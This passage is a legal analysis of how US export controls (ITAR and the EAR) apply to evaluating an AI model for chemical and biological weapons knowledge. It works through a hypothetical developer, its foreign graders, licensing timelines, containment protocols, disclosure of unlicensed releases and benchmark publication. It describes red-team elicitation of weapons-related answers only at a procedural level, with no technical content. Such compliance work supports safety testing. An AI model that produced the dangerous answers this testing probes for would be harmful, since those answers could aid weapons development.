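In July 2024 the State Department (2024) proposed a new definition of "defense service" that would cover "training or consulting". It said the words would clarify the existing control without extending it, and that the control includes giving foreign persons the means to run their own training. By that account, a pack that Ostrander writes so that Calderbrook can train its own graders to recognise a working munitions protocol may already be a defense service. The department also proposed adding "disabling" and "degradation" to the listed activities, to make clear that cyber services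 against military equipment are defense services.

The larger change would add two entries to the Munitions List, covering some help to foreign governments, units and forces, or their agents, even when no defense article is involved. One would cover military assistance, and the other would cover assistance with intelligence activities "for compensation", which the department said could include gifts or political favours. An American who evaluates models for a foreign government would have to consider whether the work supports that government's intelligence agencies. Both entries would exclude training that consists entirely of commonly taught principles, but the department did not propose that exclusion for help with defense articles.

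As of 8 June 2026, the proposal had not become law and the old definition was still in force. Export Compliance Daily's *DDTC Regulatory Agenda Previews USML Updates, ITAR Changes* (2025) reported that an update to the definition was still on the department's spring 2025 agenda, as one of the ten rulemakings that Holland & Knight (2025) counted. A lawyer should check whether a later rule has changed the old definition before relying on it.

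The State Department did finish one related change with a December 2025 rule responding to comments on an exemption that lets authorised users in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States provide defense services to one another without a licence. The exemption probably would not help Stein, even if Calderbrook became an authorised user, because Bloomfield and colleagues report that the exemptions for these allies exclude controlled information about biological agents.

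### "Support" for a weapons programme

Section 744.6 of the EAR, *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, forbids US persons to "support" the design, development, production or maintenance of chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world without a licence. The bans on support for nuclear explosive devices and missiles depend on the country. For this section, "US person" includes anyone in the United States, so the rule binds Karimi and Paulo Freitas in San Francisco as well as Stein in Bristol.

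Unlike ITAR's rule, this one does not require a foreign recipient, so Pruitt could break it by helping another American or by working alone. But BIS requires a licence only when no other agency regulates the activity. If Stein's coaching is a defense service, she needs approval from DDTC, not BIS.

"Support" includes moving items that are not subject to the EAR, or facilitating their movement, while knowing they will be used in a weapon. It also includes performing "any contract, service, or employment you know may assist or benefit" a weapons effort, which is the part that worries evaluators.

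The phrase used to be narrower. In a 2019 version of the Code of Federal Regulations, the ban covered work that a US person knew "will directly assist" in making or using such weapons. Since BIS rewrote the section in January 2021, the ban can also cover help that is indirect or only possible.

"Knowledge" is also broad because, according to BIS, it includes "reason to know" as well as positive knowledge. Read literally, the two terms together could cover a person who has reason to know that their work might help someone make a weapon.

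The weapons ban in section 744.6 has no exclusion for published information or the results of fundamental research, although BIS wrote one into the same section's restrictions on helping with advanced chipmaking in China and certain other places. An evaluator who used only journal articles therefore can't assume that the ban doesn't apply.

### Does eliciting a dangerous answer count?

Bloomfield and colleagues imagine a US citizen on a safety team who gets a model to describe steps towards modifying a pathogen for use as a weapon. They think this should not be a violation, because testing an AI system is fundamentally different from developing a biological weapon, and good-faith work to prevent misuse should not count as helping to develop one. They note that BIS has not confirmed this reading and want it to do so. They worry that until it does, researchers may avoid such tests for fear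 of prison.

The text gives good support to their reading that the ban does not cover a contained test. The ban applies to helping with a weapon's design, development or production, and a contained test involves no weapons effort to help. The examples of support that BIS lists, such as financing, transporting and storing, also suggest dealings with a real programme. BIS's licensing policy supports the same reading, because BIS denies an application if the support would make a "material contribution" to the weapon, and an answer that stays in a locked folder makes no contribution.

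The opposing argument depends on the word "design". A person can help design something on paper without meaning to build it. If a model proposes a new weapon and an expert improves the proposal, the expert has arguably helped design a weapon, whatever the reason. The section has no exception for safety work. It excludes some US government employees and contractors from its ban on supporting foreign military intelligence, but not from its ban on chemical and biological weapons.

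That omission supports either side. BIS knew how to write an exclusion and did not write one here, which suggests it wanted none. Alternatively, it may have thought that defensive work was never support for a weapon, since otherwise every government contractor who studies a biological threat might need a licence.

Bloomfield and colleagues seem to have the better argument for ordinary evaluation. Asking a model 200 questions and scoring the answers helps nobody make a weapon. The risk is greater in long, open-ended design tasks, where specialists work with the model and correct its mistakes. Criminal liability would still require wilfulness, so a researcher who honestly believed the test was lawful should not face prison. But civil liability under the EAR generally doesn't depend on good faith, and "know" in this section may only mean having reason to know what the work could assist.

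*End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls*, BIS's companion to the State Department's 2024 proposal, would have clarified the definition of "support" and widened controls on military and intelligence users. The text in force in August 2026 did not include the wider controls.

### Sending material to someone who will misuse it

A neighbouring rule, section 744.4, covers items but not services. BIS's *Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses* bars anyone from exporting or transferring an item subject to the EAR without a licence if they know that someone *will* use it in a chemical or biological weapon. The item can be an unlisted file, but published information is not subject to the EAR, so it falls outside this rule. The word "will" also makes the rule narrower than the ban on support. Sending Bevan a question set to grade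 does not require a licence under this rule unless Ostrander has reason to know that Bevan or someone else will use it in such a weapon.

BIS can also require a licence under this rule by sending an is-informed letter. No licence exception applies to the weapons bans in either section.

BIS (2025) applied these weapons rules to AI in a policy statement on 13 May 2025. It warned that suppliers may need a licence to provide advanced chips for training an AI model if they know the model will serve a weapons or military-intelligence purpose. The warning applies only to training for companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. It also covers US persons whose services may assist that training.

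The statement does not mention safety testing or cover a British grader. But it shows that BIS thinks services to an AI developer can count as "support". Elicitation can involve tuning a model on specialist data, which fits the statement's description of training. An American consultant who did that for a Chinese developer would need to find out what the model was for.

The statement also reminds companies that they may not "self-blind" to avoid a licence requirement, so a developer that skipped a test to avoid learning the answer would have difficulty claiming that it did not know. If Ostrander runs the test and finds that its model gives real help with a weapon, it can no longer say that it had no reason to suspect this. It is unclear whether releasing the model would then be a service that "may assist" a weapons effort, and BIS has not applied the ban that way. General awareness that some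 user might misuse a product is weaker than knowledge of a particular programme.

### Writing purpose and containment into the protocol

A written protocol is mainly useful under the EAR, where it can show what the team knew and what it expected to happen to the answers. It is not permission, and under ITAR a good purpose alone does not remove a service from control. When BIS reviews a licence application under section 744.4, it considers the specific end use, how much the export would contribute to a weapon, the importing country's non-proliferation record and any assurances against misuse. Ostrander can use the same points to plan its test.

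| Entry | What Ostrander might write | What it helps to show |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The results will decide whether Ostrander releases the model, and with which safeguards | The end use of the material |
| Stopping point | Testers stop when they can score an answer, and do not improve it further | Staff did not develop a design |
| Physical work | Nobody will make, order or try anything that an answer describes | No contribution to a weapon |
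| People | Each tester's name, employer, status, screening result and tasks | Who received help, and what Ostrander knew about them |
| Coaching | Foreign graders receive the marking rules, and US graders handle answers about Munitions List agents | No unapproved defense service |
| Outputs | The folder for each kind of answer, the people who may open it, and the date of deletion | Low risk of diversion |
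| Assurances | Calderbrook promises in writing to use the material only for grading | A commitment against misuse |
| Warning signs | Staff report any request for answers that a tester does not need | Ostrander did not ignore evidence |

The stopping point needs the most thought, because elicitation is meant to find the limit of what a model can do. Pruitt could let testers try new prompts until the model succeeds or time runs out, but forbid them to supply missing steps. If a task requires an expert to work alongside the model, she should have a lawyer review the task before it starts.

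The conditions that Bloomfield and colleagues suggest for a future exemption are useful now: personnel screening, a biosecurity protocol for the organisation, records that the government can inspect, and periodic audits. To keep records without leaving extra copies of dangerous material, Ostrander can keep one restricted set itself and require Calderbrook to delete its copies.

Pruitt should date the protocol before the first prompt and record any departure from it. Ignoring the protocol could be worse than not having one, because it would show that Ostrander understood the risk. Each coaching session also needs a short record of the date, the people present, the subject and the sources used. Stein should keep the same record in Bristol, where her colleagues may not realise that US law applies to a conversation within their own office.

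## Obtaining a ruling, a licence or an exemption

Ostrander has 33 files that Mehdi Karimi and Gareth Bevan may not open. Reviewers have not settled the status of 23 of them. Another five concern the two toxins that need a licence for every country, and the last five contain technical data. A ruling could settle the status of the 23, while the other ten need a licence or an exception. These routes take from days to months, and Ostrander wants to release its model in six weeks.

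### Asking an agency to decide

A company can file a commodity-jurisdiction request to have DDTC determine whether the Munitions List covers an item. This suits a file on which competent reviewers disagree, such as a transcript proposing a modified organism that might be a defense article. Under the August 2026 text of eCFR's *Commodity jurisdiction determination requests*, the applicant files Form DS-4076 online, and DDTC consults the Defense and Commerce Departments. A company does not have to register with DDTC first.

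DDTC must send a preliminary response within 10 working days of receiving a complete request, but it has no deadline for the final ruling. After 45 days without a final ruling, the applicant may ask for expedited processing. An applicant can appeal the ruling to a deputy assistant secretary of state, who has 30 days to answer, and then to the assistant secretary.

DDTC considers an item's form, fit, function and performance, and the history of its design and use. These criteria suit physical items, such as valves, better than transcripts. For a transcript, Ostrander would have to explain which agent the answer concerns, which steps Ostrander found in public sources, and whether an expert thinks the procedure would work.

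A favourable ruling does not let Ostrander share the file. BIS's *Commodity Jurisdiction* states that a determination only identifies the agency responsible for licensing and does not approve an export. Ostrander should treat the file as ITAR-controlled until DDTC answers. The request also shows dangerous text to more people, so it makes sense to ask DDTC how to submit it and to send only the disputed passage. One request about a typical file would probably help more than 23 separate ones, because the same question is likely to recur in the next test.

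If the Munitions List clearly does not cover a file but its ECCN is uncertain, the company can send BIS a classification request. Ostrander might do this for a troubleshooting answer that could be either 1E001 or EAR99. The EAR set a target of 14 calendar days for a reply. A BIS classification cannot remove an item from ITAR control, so a company with doubts about both lists should go to DDTC first.

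An advisory opinion is better for a question about the rules themselves. Ostrander could ask BIS whether eliciting a weapons answer in a contained test counts as "support" for a weapons programme, or whether a procedure assembled from published steps still counts as published. BIS aims to answer within 30 days, and companies relied on its cloud-computing opinions for years. But an opinion covers only the facts in the request, and it doesn't commit BIS to granting a later licence. DDTC also gives advisory opinions, and Carol Stein's coaching of a foreign grader would be a good subject for one.

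### EAR material that needs no licence

For most of Ostrander's listed biology, the quickest route is to check the recipient's country. BIS used to require a licence to send listed pathogens, toxins and their technology to any destination. In December 2023 it lifted that requirement for most of them when they go to members of the Australia Group, in a rule published in the Federal Register.

The two excepted toxins, in paragraphs d.15 and d.16, and their genetic elements still need a licence for every destination. In April 2024 BIS (2024) removed other EAR licence requirements for Australia and the United Kingdom to support defence cooperation with them, but it kept the requirement for the toxins.

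License Exception STA lets exporters send many controlled items to close allies without a licence, but according to the eCFR it excludes technology for listed human, animal and plant pathogens and for two toxins. The exception lists the toxins as d.14 and d.15, one place off from the numbering in the licence rule, probably because one provision missed a renumbering. A reviewer should therefore identify the toxin by name before relying on either paragraph.

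License Exception GOV covers transfers to governments. As of June 2026, paragraph (c) of the text in eCFR's *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* covers items "consigned to and for the official use" of an agency of a cooperating government, within the territory of any such government. The cooperating governments include Singapore, Taiwan and the members of a listed group of countries. The paragraph does not require a joint programme, so it is broader than the description by Bloomfield and colleagues, who describe the exception as available to a foreign ministry that is working with the United States or an ally on counterproliferation or biodefence.

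The exclusions in paragraph (c) of GOV include items controlled for nuclear non-proliferation reasons, cybersecurity items, and items barred by one paragraph of the STA rule. The STA rule's bar on pathogen technology is in a different paragraph, so paragraph (c) of GOV does not appear to exclude biological technology. A separate part of GOV, for contractors supporting a US government programme with a foreign partner, does exclude anything controlled for chemical or biological weapons reasons. A lawyer who reads only that part could wrongly conclude that the whole exception is unavailable.

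### Applying to BIS

Paulo Freitas needs a licence for every listed toxin file, and Karimi and Bevan need one for the five files on the excepted toxins. For an employee in the United States, BIS expects the application to describe the technology and its ECCN, the employee's background and immigration status, the work, and the safeguards against wider access, which a technology control plan can supply. BIS then decides case by case whether the release would contribute materially to a chemical or biological weapon.

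BIS has nine calendar days for its first review. It may then refer the application to other departments, which have 30 days to make a recommendation. If the departments disagree, the case goes to senior committees, and BIS must resolve the case or refer it to the president within 90 days of receiving the application. Some periods don't count towards these limits, such as the time an applicant takes to answer a question. Applications took 38 days on average in the 2023 fiscal year.

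*Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a more recent and less encouraging report from the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on a survey of 31 US technology exporters between January and March 2026. Of those who answered the question, 56 per cent reported average reviews of more than 180 days, and only 22 per cent reported averages within the legal limit. Respondents also complained of particularly long delays for deemed export licences, the kind Freitas needs.

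The survey probably exaggerates the wait Ostrander should expect. Trade associations with an interest in faster licensing distributed it, two-thirds of the firms were in the chip industry, and some respondents thought BIS was holding up applications for China. But the seven firms whose main markets did not include China still reported a median of 135 days, though that figure is rough because the group is so small. IAPS also notes that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that his agency was applying more scrutiny to licences.

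BIS expedites some applications. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, these must be urgently required to protect national security or the safety of life and property, and BIS gives support for military operations as an example. Ostrander could argue that a weapons test serves national security, but it would have more trouble explaining the urgency because it chose the release date itself.

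A company that tests models regularly should apply for a multi-year licence. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that both agencies can grant multi-year authorisations for repeated transfers to named foreign parties. BIS licences normally run for four years. If Ostrander released a model every three months, one licence could cover up to 16 tests, which would make even a long initial wait easier to accept.

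Most of the transcripts don't exist when Ostrander applies, so if the application described only the present question bank, the licence might not cover what the model writes next month. It should describe the subjects, the ECCNs and the kinds of answer Ostrander expects. A new employee or a new subject outside that description would need further approval.

### Applying to DDTC

Under ITAR, companies that make or export defense articles in the United States must first register. The fee for new registrants has been $3,000 a year since January 2025. ITAR exempts businesses that only produce unclassified technical data from registration, which might describe Ostrander today. The exemption is little use to a company that wants a licence, because DDTC normally requires registration before issuing one.

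The usual licence is the DSP-5. It covers permanent exports of defense articles and, when permitted, unclassified technical data (Congressional Research Service, 2026). DDTC can also use a single DSP-5 to authorise an employer to share the described technical data with a named foreign employee and provide related training. This authorisation lasts for up to four years or until the employee's permission to stay in the country ends, whichever comes first.

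A technical assistance agreement fits Calderbrook better than a DSP-5 if Stein is going to coach Bevan on Munitions List answers, because ITAR uses agreements for defense services and wider exchanges of technical data. The agreement is a contract between the American and foreign parties that DDTC approves in advance. It sets out the data and services, the countries involved and the limits on passing anything on, and it should account for any Calderbrook staff who hold other nationalities. If the firm only needs to read a few files, a DSP-5 is simpler.

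Because the five ITAR files concern Significant Military Equipment, DDTC may also want a DSP-83, a certificate in which the foreign recipient promises not to transfer the material or use it for another purpose. Ostrander should ask DDTC early whether it needs one, because collecting the recipient's signature can delay the application.

At an event in September 2025, a State Department official said that applications involving South Korea had taken an average of 39 days over three years, against a general average of 43 (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). DDTC had denied only three of the South Korean applications, but it had returned almost 28 per cent without action because they were incomplete or the agency needed more information. An applicant dealing with a close ally is therefore apparently more likely to have an application returned than denied. DDTC has published monthly average processing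 times on its home page since July 2025 (Miller, 2025, *DDTC Launches License Statistics Tracker*), so a team can check the current figure before it plans a test.

### Why the allied exemptions do not help

Since September 2024, ITAR has had an exemption for trade among the AUKUS countries (Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States). Section 126.7 lets registered US persons, the three governments, and approved British and Australian companies, called Authorized Users, exchange most defense articles and services within the three countries without a licence. The State Department counted more than 700 Authorized Users by December 2025.

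Calderbrook could apply to become one, but the exemption would still not cover the five files, because it does not apply to anything on the Excluded Technology List. That list is *Supplement No. 2 to Part 126* of the Code of Federal Regulations. The December 2025 text excludes the articles in paragraphs (a) and (b) of Category XIV, which are the chemical and biological agents, along with directly related technical data and defense services. The same row excludes the government-funded simulation tools for designing such weapons. Another row excludes all of Category XVI, on nuclear effects, and others exclude most of the items on the missile control list.

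Congress appears to have left the department little choice, because the Arms Export Control Act requires exemptions for these allies to exclude toxicological and biological agents, among other items. The Canadian exemption has a different legal basis, but it does not cover information about these agents either.

The department has promised to review the list every year for its first five years, so a team should check the current version. The most recent ITAR changes do not seem to have changed this row. The law firm Crowell & Moring summarised two rules the department issued on 18 September 2026, one on underwater vehicles and the other on its policy of denial for certain countries.

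ITAR provides expedited licence processing for exports to Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom that no exemption covers, including items on the Excluded Technology List. The limit is 30 days for applications related to a government-to-government agreement and 45 days for others. Over three months, the department found that about 18 per cent of licence requests for Australia and the United Kingdom fell under the list, and it processed them in an average of 16.6 days. That average covers many kinds of equipment, and a request to send a British grader instructions for a biological weapon may well take longer because other departments will want to review it.

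### Sharing with the UK AI Security Institute

Ostrander also wants to send its results to the UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's science and technology department. Ostrander can send the scores and most of the findings at once because they are outside both regimes. It can also send the 90 files on ordinary listed biology at once, because the United Kingdom belongs to the Australia Group.

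License Exception GOV looks suitable for the five files on the two excepted toxins, because the institute is a government body in a cooperating country and assessing a model's dangers is its official work. If the institute passed the files to a private contractor to grade, the exception would probably not cover the transfer, because the contractor is not a government agency. Ostrander should get written confirmation that only the institute's own staff will use the files, and should ask how it treats staff who are not British.

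The five ITAR files need a licence. British government departments qualify for the AUKUS exemption without becoming Authorized Users, but the Excluded Technology List applies to them too. Ostrander could instead send a finding, written by a US person, that leaves out the technical details. That may be all the institute needs for its assessment.

A US agency may be able to send more than a company can. The EAR's licence exception GOV covers transfers that an American agency makes to carry out a lawful programme with a foreign government, and ITAR section 126.4 has a comparable exemption for transfers by or for the US government. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could look into both if it ran a joint test with the institute. But GOV doesn't apply when the agency merely acts as a "transmittal agent" for someone else, so Ostrander can't avoid the rules by asking an official to forward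 its email.

If the institute questioned the model directly, nobody could classify the answers before they reached London. Ostrander could block answers on Munitions List subjects, or obtain a licence that covers them in advance. If the institute also tested the model's hacking ability, Ostrander would need another legal basis for exporting any cybersecurity items, because GOV excludes them.

### A calendar for Ostrander

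Suppose that day 1 is a Monday and Ostrander will release its model on day 42. Testing runs from day 15 to day 35. For the table, also suppose that every application is complete on day 5 and that DDTC registration, if Ostrander needs it, takes 30 days.

| Request | Time allowed for it | Answer expected |
|---|---|---|
| Commodity-jurisdiction request | 10 working days for a preliminary response | Day 19, with no fixed date for the ruling |
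| BIS classification | 14 days | Day 19 |
| BIS advisory opinion | 30 days | Day 35 |
| EAR licence for Freitas | 38 days (2023 average) | Day 43 |
| The same | 90 days (legal limit) | Day 95 |
| The same | 135 days (survey median outside China) | Day 140 |
| ITAR licence for Bevan, with Ostrander already registered | 16.6 days (average for excluded items) | Day 22 |
| The same | 45 days (expedited limit) | Day 50 |
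| ITAR licence for Bevan, with registration first | 30 days plus 16.6 | Day 52 |
| ITAR licence for Freitas, with Ostrander already registered | 43 days (general average) | Day 48 |

Only Bevan's ITAR licence could arrive during the test. If Ostrander is already registered and DDTC works at its average speed, Bevan could read the ITAR files during the last two weeks of the test. An ITAR application for Karimi is hardly worth filing because he is an Iranian citizen.

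Ostrander therefore has a choice among waiting, using only US persons and dividing the material.

| Choice | Testing begins | Who can work on the files | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply and wait | After day 42 for Freitas, even at average speed | Probably everyone, except Karimi on the ITAR files | The release slips by weeks or months |
| US persons only | Day 15 | Joan Pruitt, Anh Tran, and Stein if she comes to San Francisco | The team loses its microbiologist, its engineer and a grader |
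| Divide the material | Day 15 | Everyone on 444 files; Karimi, Bevan and Stein on another 90 | US persons spend most of their time reviewing |

Waiting makes sense only if the test needs a particular foreign expert. A US-only team is simple to run and may suit a short test with few questions, but it excludes far more people than the rules require.

Dividing the material is the best of the three options for this release, provided Ostrander can review it in time. The 200 questions and 12 agent tasks exist before testing begins. At five minutes each, a first look takes about 18 hours. If a quarter of the items then need two hours each from an expert, the total is about 124 hours, which two people can finish in eight working days.

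The transcripts are harder because they arrive during the test. A first look at all 350 takes about 29 hours. If 97 need an expert, that adds 194 hours. Two full-time reviewers have 240 hours in three weeks, so they would finish with 17 hours to spare. But Pruitt and Tran are the only US persons in San Francisco, and they also have to run the restricted sessions. Stein would have to fly over, or Ostrander would have to hire another US person as a reviewer. Otherwise, the *Hold* folder would grow every day and Karimi would spend the last week waiting for files.

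If the reviewers fall behind, they should clear files first where a foreign specialist's opinion could change the release decision.

Ostrander should still file its licence applications on day 5. The licences will arrive too late for most of this test, but multi-year licences would be ready for the next one. Ostrander could leave Freitas out of the first set of applications, since he does not need to read the controlled answers to do his job.

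### When controlled material has already gone out

Companies often find an unlicensed release through a routine check. An access log may show an unexpected name, or a reviewer may change a file's marking after colleagues have read it. A visa petition or licence application can also reveal a release, because someone has to ask what the employee has had access to.

Suppose Pruitt discovers on day 20 that a transcript marked *EAR99* explains how to make a Munitions List agent. According to the log, Karimi opened it on day 18 and Calderbrook downloaded a copy on day 19.

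Pruitt should first close the file to everyone who lacks permission. Calderbrook should lock its copy and stop using it, but should not forward or delete it yet, even though its contract requires deletion when the work ends. Investigators may need to see what it received, and once a company knows of an EAR violation, further dealings in the same item can be a separate offence. Pruitt should also save the logs, list everyone who read the file, and look for other files with the same mistake. When she interviews Karimi, she can ask whether he copied or discussed the transcript, without asking him to repeat its contents.

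A US reviewer should also check that the file is controlled. If every step is available in a public library, there may have been no violation. But the check should take days at most, because ITAR treats Karimi's reading as an export to Iran. Section 126.1 requires anyone who knows, or has reason to know, of an export to a country under a US arms embargo to inform DDTC immediately. Reporting the copy in Bristol is voluntary, though it would be strange to leave it out.

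Under section 127.12, a company should send DDTC a short first notice as soon as it discovers a violation, and a full account within 60 calendar days of that notice. If Pruitt sends the notice on day 21, the full account is due by day 81. The full account should explain what happened, who received the data, why the controls failed and what the company has changed. The State Department has written these disclosure provisions into the terms that Authorized Users accept, so a British firm that has joined the AUKUS scheme has also agreed to them.

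BIS has a separate process for reporting EAR violations. A company can report a minor or technical violation briefly, but for a significant one it sends a first notice and then has 180 days to submit the full report. If Ostrander suspects a deliberate violation, it needs a criminal lawyer before it writes to either agency, because the Justice Department handles wilful violations and has its own disclosure policy.

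Both agencies reduce penalties for companies that voluntarily disclose violations, and they close most disclosures without a fine. A disclosure earns credit only if it arrives before the government learns of the violation, and DDTC may count a company's failure to disclose against it if the agency finds out some other way. Under guidelines that BIS revised in September 2024, the starting point for a fine in an ordinary case is up to half the value of the transaction if the company disclosed the violation. Deliberately choosing not to report a significant violation increases the fine. Because a transcript has no price, it is hard to estimate how much disclosure would reduce the fine.

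Disclosure doesn't guarantee leniency, though, since BAE Systems' US subsidiary had itself reported the breaches behind its $36 million settlement.

The case closest to Ostrander's position is much smaller. In 2014 Intevac, a manufacturer in Santa Clara, California, agreed to pay $115,000 to settle BIS charges that included releasing controlled technology to a Russian employee without a licence. Intevac had realised it needed a licence and applied for one, but according to BIS the employee's access continued while the application was pending. The application became evidence that the company knew the rule. If Ostrander applies for a licence for Freitas, Pruitt should check on the day of filing that Freitas cannot open any of the files named in the application.

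## Publishing benchmarks and results

Ostrander plans to publish its scores and a few sample questions. Suppose Joan Pruitt also wants to post the whole question set with its answer key, so that other developers can run the same test. The exclusions for public information cover facts that are already public, but BIS and DDTC differ on whether Ostrander may be the first to make a controlled fact public.

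### First publication under the EAR

Unclassified technology is no longer subject to the EAR once anyone may obtain it and share it, with a few exceptions such as files for 3D-printing guns. When BIS rewrote its definition of "published" in 2016, one commenter objected that a company could apparently remove technology from control just by releasing it. Another called internet posting a "loophole" because a site might be obscure and the rule set no minimum time online. BIS confirmed that published technology is not subject to the EAR and did not change the wording.

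BIS had already dealt with the act of publishing in its old Supplement No. 1, where a scientist asked whether sending a paper on a listed subject to a foreign publisher required a licence. BIS answered that it did not, because the planned publication would make the results public. So if Pruitt posts an unpublished remedy that works only for a listed toxin, and anyone may read and repost it, she probably needs no licence from BIS.

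The exclusion can apply before publication. Under the text in eCFR's *Published*, an author who intends to make a manuscript or computer-readable dataset public if it is accepted may send it to co-authors, journal editors and reviewers, at home or abroad, and to organisers of open conferences. Pruitt could therefore send the full key to a journal's referee in Brazil. She could not send it to Gareth Bevan under this provision by calling him a reviewer, because he grades answers for a company. He would qualify if he were a genuine co-author of a paper that would include the key, but only while Ostrander intended to publish the key.

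Ostrander also needs the right to release the material. Calderbrook wrote some of Ostrander's questions and may own them, and a detail that Carol Stein learned in an earlier job may be her former employer's trade secret. When a commenter pointed out that the definition does not address information posted by someone other than its rightful owner, BIS agreed and said that other laws cover such cases.

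Leaked material is harder to classify. If a Calderbrook employee posted the key without permission, the key would seem to meet the definition of "published", which depends on public availability and does not mention consent. BIS has not directly confirmed this, so Ostrander should keep its own copies restricted while it seeks advice.

Publication does not protect someone who intends to help an attacker. The EAR's ban on supporting a weapons programme has no exclusion for published information. A separate federal law makes it a crime to distribute instructions for a weapon of mass destruction with the intent that someone use them in a violent crime.

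### DDTC and the 2015 proposal

DDTC considers posting technical data on a public website to be an export that needs authorisation, because foreigners can read it.

On 3 June 2015 the State Department proposed writing into ITAR a requirement to get approval before releasing technical data to the public. The approval would have had to come from the department itself, the Defense Department's Office of Security Review, a government contracting authority with power to release the data, or another official with that power. The requirement would have covered websites, conference talks, books and journal articles. Results of fundamental research, commonly taught principles and information in patents would have been exempt.

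Data published without approval would have remained under ITAR. Passing it on would have been a violation only if the person knew the first release was unapproved. But the department noted that the government could tell a person about the missing approval, and any further sharing after that would be a violation.

The State Department described these requirements as "not new", which is only partly convincing. An earlier version of ITAR expected people to get approval before publishing technical data, which the Justice Department and the House of Representatives both considered an unconstitutional restraint. The State Department revised the rules in 1984 to reflect those concerns, as a federal court in New York recounted in *Stagg P.C. v. U.S. Department of State* (2016). The current text in the Code of Federal Regulations mentions government approval in only one of the eight public-domain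 channels, the one for public release in any form. If every channel required approval, that condition would be unnecessary.

Thirty commenters complained about the proposal to BIS, which replied that it could not change the State Department's rules. In June 2016 the State Department adopted part of the 2015 package and left the definition of public domain for later. It also dropped a proposed paragraph that would have listed posting technical data on a public network as an export, but said existing controls would "remain in place" in the meantime. State has therefore neither adopted the prior-approval rule nor given up the view behind it. According to PolicyRisk's *State Dept Seeks Comments on Secret Defense Export Form*, the department was also taking comments until 30 November 2026 on a review of the Munitions List and related definitions, so a team should read the current section 120.34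 before publishing.

### What the *Stagg* case settled

Christopher Stagg's New York law firm wanted to combine and republish technical information from public sources, and sued because it feared that the State Department would demand a licence. In 2019 Judge Katherine Polk Failla rejected the department's reading of ITAR, writing that the regulations did not "mention, or conceivably imply" that information needs prior authorisation to be in the public domain, Courthouse News reported.

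Two of her other findings are less helpful to publishers. According to the case summary on Midpage, she held that the eight channels are a complete list. A digital library can count as a library, but the internet as a whole is not a public-domain source. She also held that uploading technical data to the public internet can be a deemed export.

These findings are consistent if the status of the information is separate from the conduct of the person who first released it. Technical data in a public library is in the public domain even if nobody approved its publication, so a later reader may repeat it. The person who first put it online may still have made an unlicensed export.

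In December 2020 the federal appeals court in New York agreed that Stagg P.C.'s plans needed no licence. Because there was no longer a live dispute about whether the licensing rule was constitutional, the court set aside Judge Failla's judgment for the State Department, according to Justia's summary of *Stagg, P.C. v. U.S. Department of State* (2020). Her reasoning can still persuade other judges, but it is not binding.

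The case is also relevant to procedures assembled from public facts, such as the one Anh Tran built from several journal articles. Courthouse News reported that the department states on its website that people need no approval to republish information from library books and other public sources. The department also wrote in 2013 that a company would be unlikely to create new non-public data by using public-domain material. That is the closest thing to an official ITAR answer on assembled procedures, and it favours Ostrander. But it allows for exceptions and would not cover Stein's correction, which did not come from a public source.

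### The First Amendment cases

American courts presume that a rule requiring people to get the government's permission before they speak, called a *prior restraint*, is unconstitutional. Mark and Scher (2025) explain in *Governing AI R&D* that a direct government ban on publication survives only if the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Courts have been more tolerant of licensing systems with procedural safeguards. No court has applied either standard to an AI evaluation, so the closest cases concern missile parts, encryption and guns.

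In *Edler* (1978), the Ninth Circuit read ITAR's term "technical data" narrowly and held that, on that reading, the licensing system was not an unconstitutional prior restraint. It reversed the company's conviction and ordered a new trial. The case concerned know-how that a firm supplied to particular French customers, which differs from posting a paper for anyone to read. In 2012, the same court rejected a First Amendment challenge from Chi Mak, an engineer convicted of trying to send naval technical data to China, which was also a private transfer.

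*Bernstein* dealt more directly with publication. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code and discuss it with other scientists. The State Department told him he needed a licence. A district court held in 1996 that source code is speech. By the time the case reached the Ninth Circuit, regulation of encryption had moved to the EAR, and in 1999 a panel held that the EAR's licensing rules for encryption were an unlawful prior restraint. The panel objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and that courts could not review their decisions. It limited its decision to source code, which people read as well as run.

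The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the panel's opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its encryption rules before the rehearing. As Mark and Scher say, *Bernstein* is not binding precedent. The panel's objections would still be somewhat persuasive against ITAR, because DDTC has no deadline for a final jurisdiction ruling and Congress has barred courts from reviewing the decision to put an item on the Munitions List.

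*Junger v. Daley* (2000) concerned Peter Junger, an Ohio law professor who wanted to post encryption source code for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department allowed him to export the printed chapter that contained the code but required a licence for the electronic version. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that a court may consider what the code does when it weighs the government's reasons for regulating it. It sent the case back without deciding whether the encryption rules were valid, since the government had just changed them.

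### The gun files

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, posted files in 2013 that let a 3D printer make a plastic pistol. DDTC told it to take them down while the State Department decided whether they were technical data. The company sued in 2015 and asked for an order letting it publish during the case. The district court refused because it found that national security outweighed the company's interest, and the Fifth Circuit upheld the refusal in 2016.

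The majority compared the harm from a mistake in either direction, without deciding whether the First Amendment protected the files. If the company eventually won, it would have lost some time, but if the government won after the files had gone online, nobody could take them back. Judge Edith Jones dissented because she thought the department had imposed an unlawful prior restraint.

The government settled in 2018 and agreed to let the company publish. A group of states sued, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the change. In 2020 the government moved many firearms from ITAR to the EAR, where the gun-file exception keeps this kind of posting subject to export controls. The Ninth Circuit allowed the transfer to take full effect in 2021, holding that Congress had barred courts from reviewing it. Part of the litigation continues in a petition filed at the Supreme Court in August 2026, which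 seeks, among other things, a ruling to resolve a disagreement among appeals courts about what the First Amendment covers.

BIS responded to printable guns by adding an exception to its definition of "published", and it could add similar ones for other subjects, such as laboratory protocols that an AI model has made easier to follow. A release plan that relies on the current definition therefore needs to be checked against the regulations just before publication.

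### A benchmark, an answer key and a transcript

The table gives the likely position if Ostrander posts each item with no restrictions on access or reuse.

| Material | EAR | ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on general science | Outside already | Outside already |
| Answer key drawn entirely from library journals | Outside already | Outside already, with support from *Stagg* |
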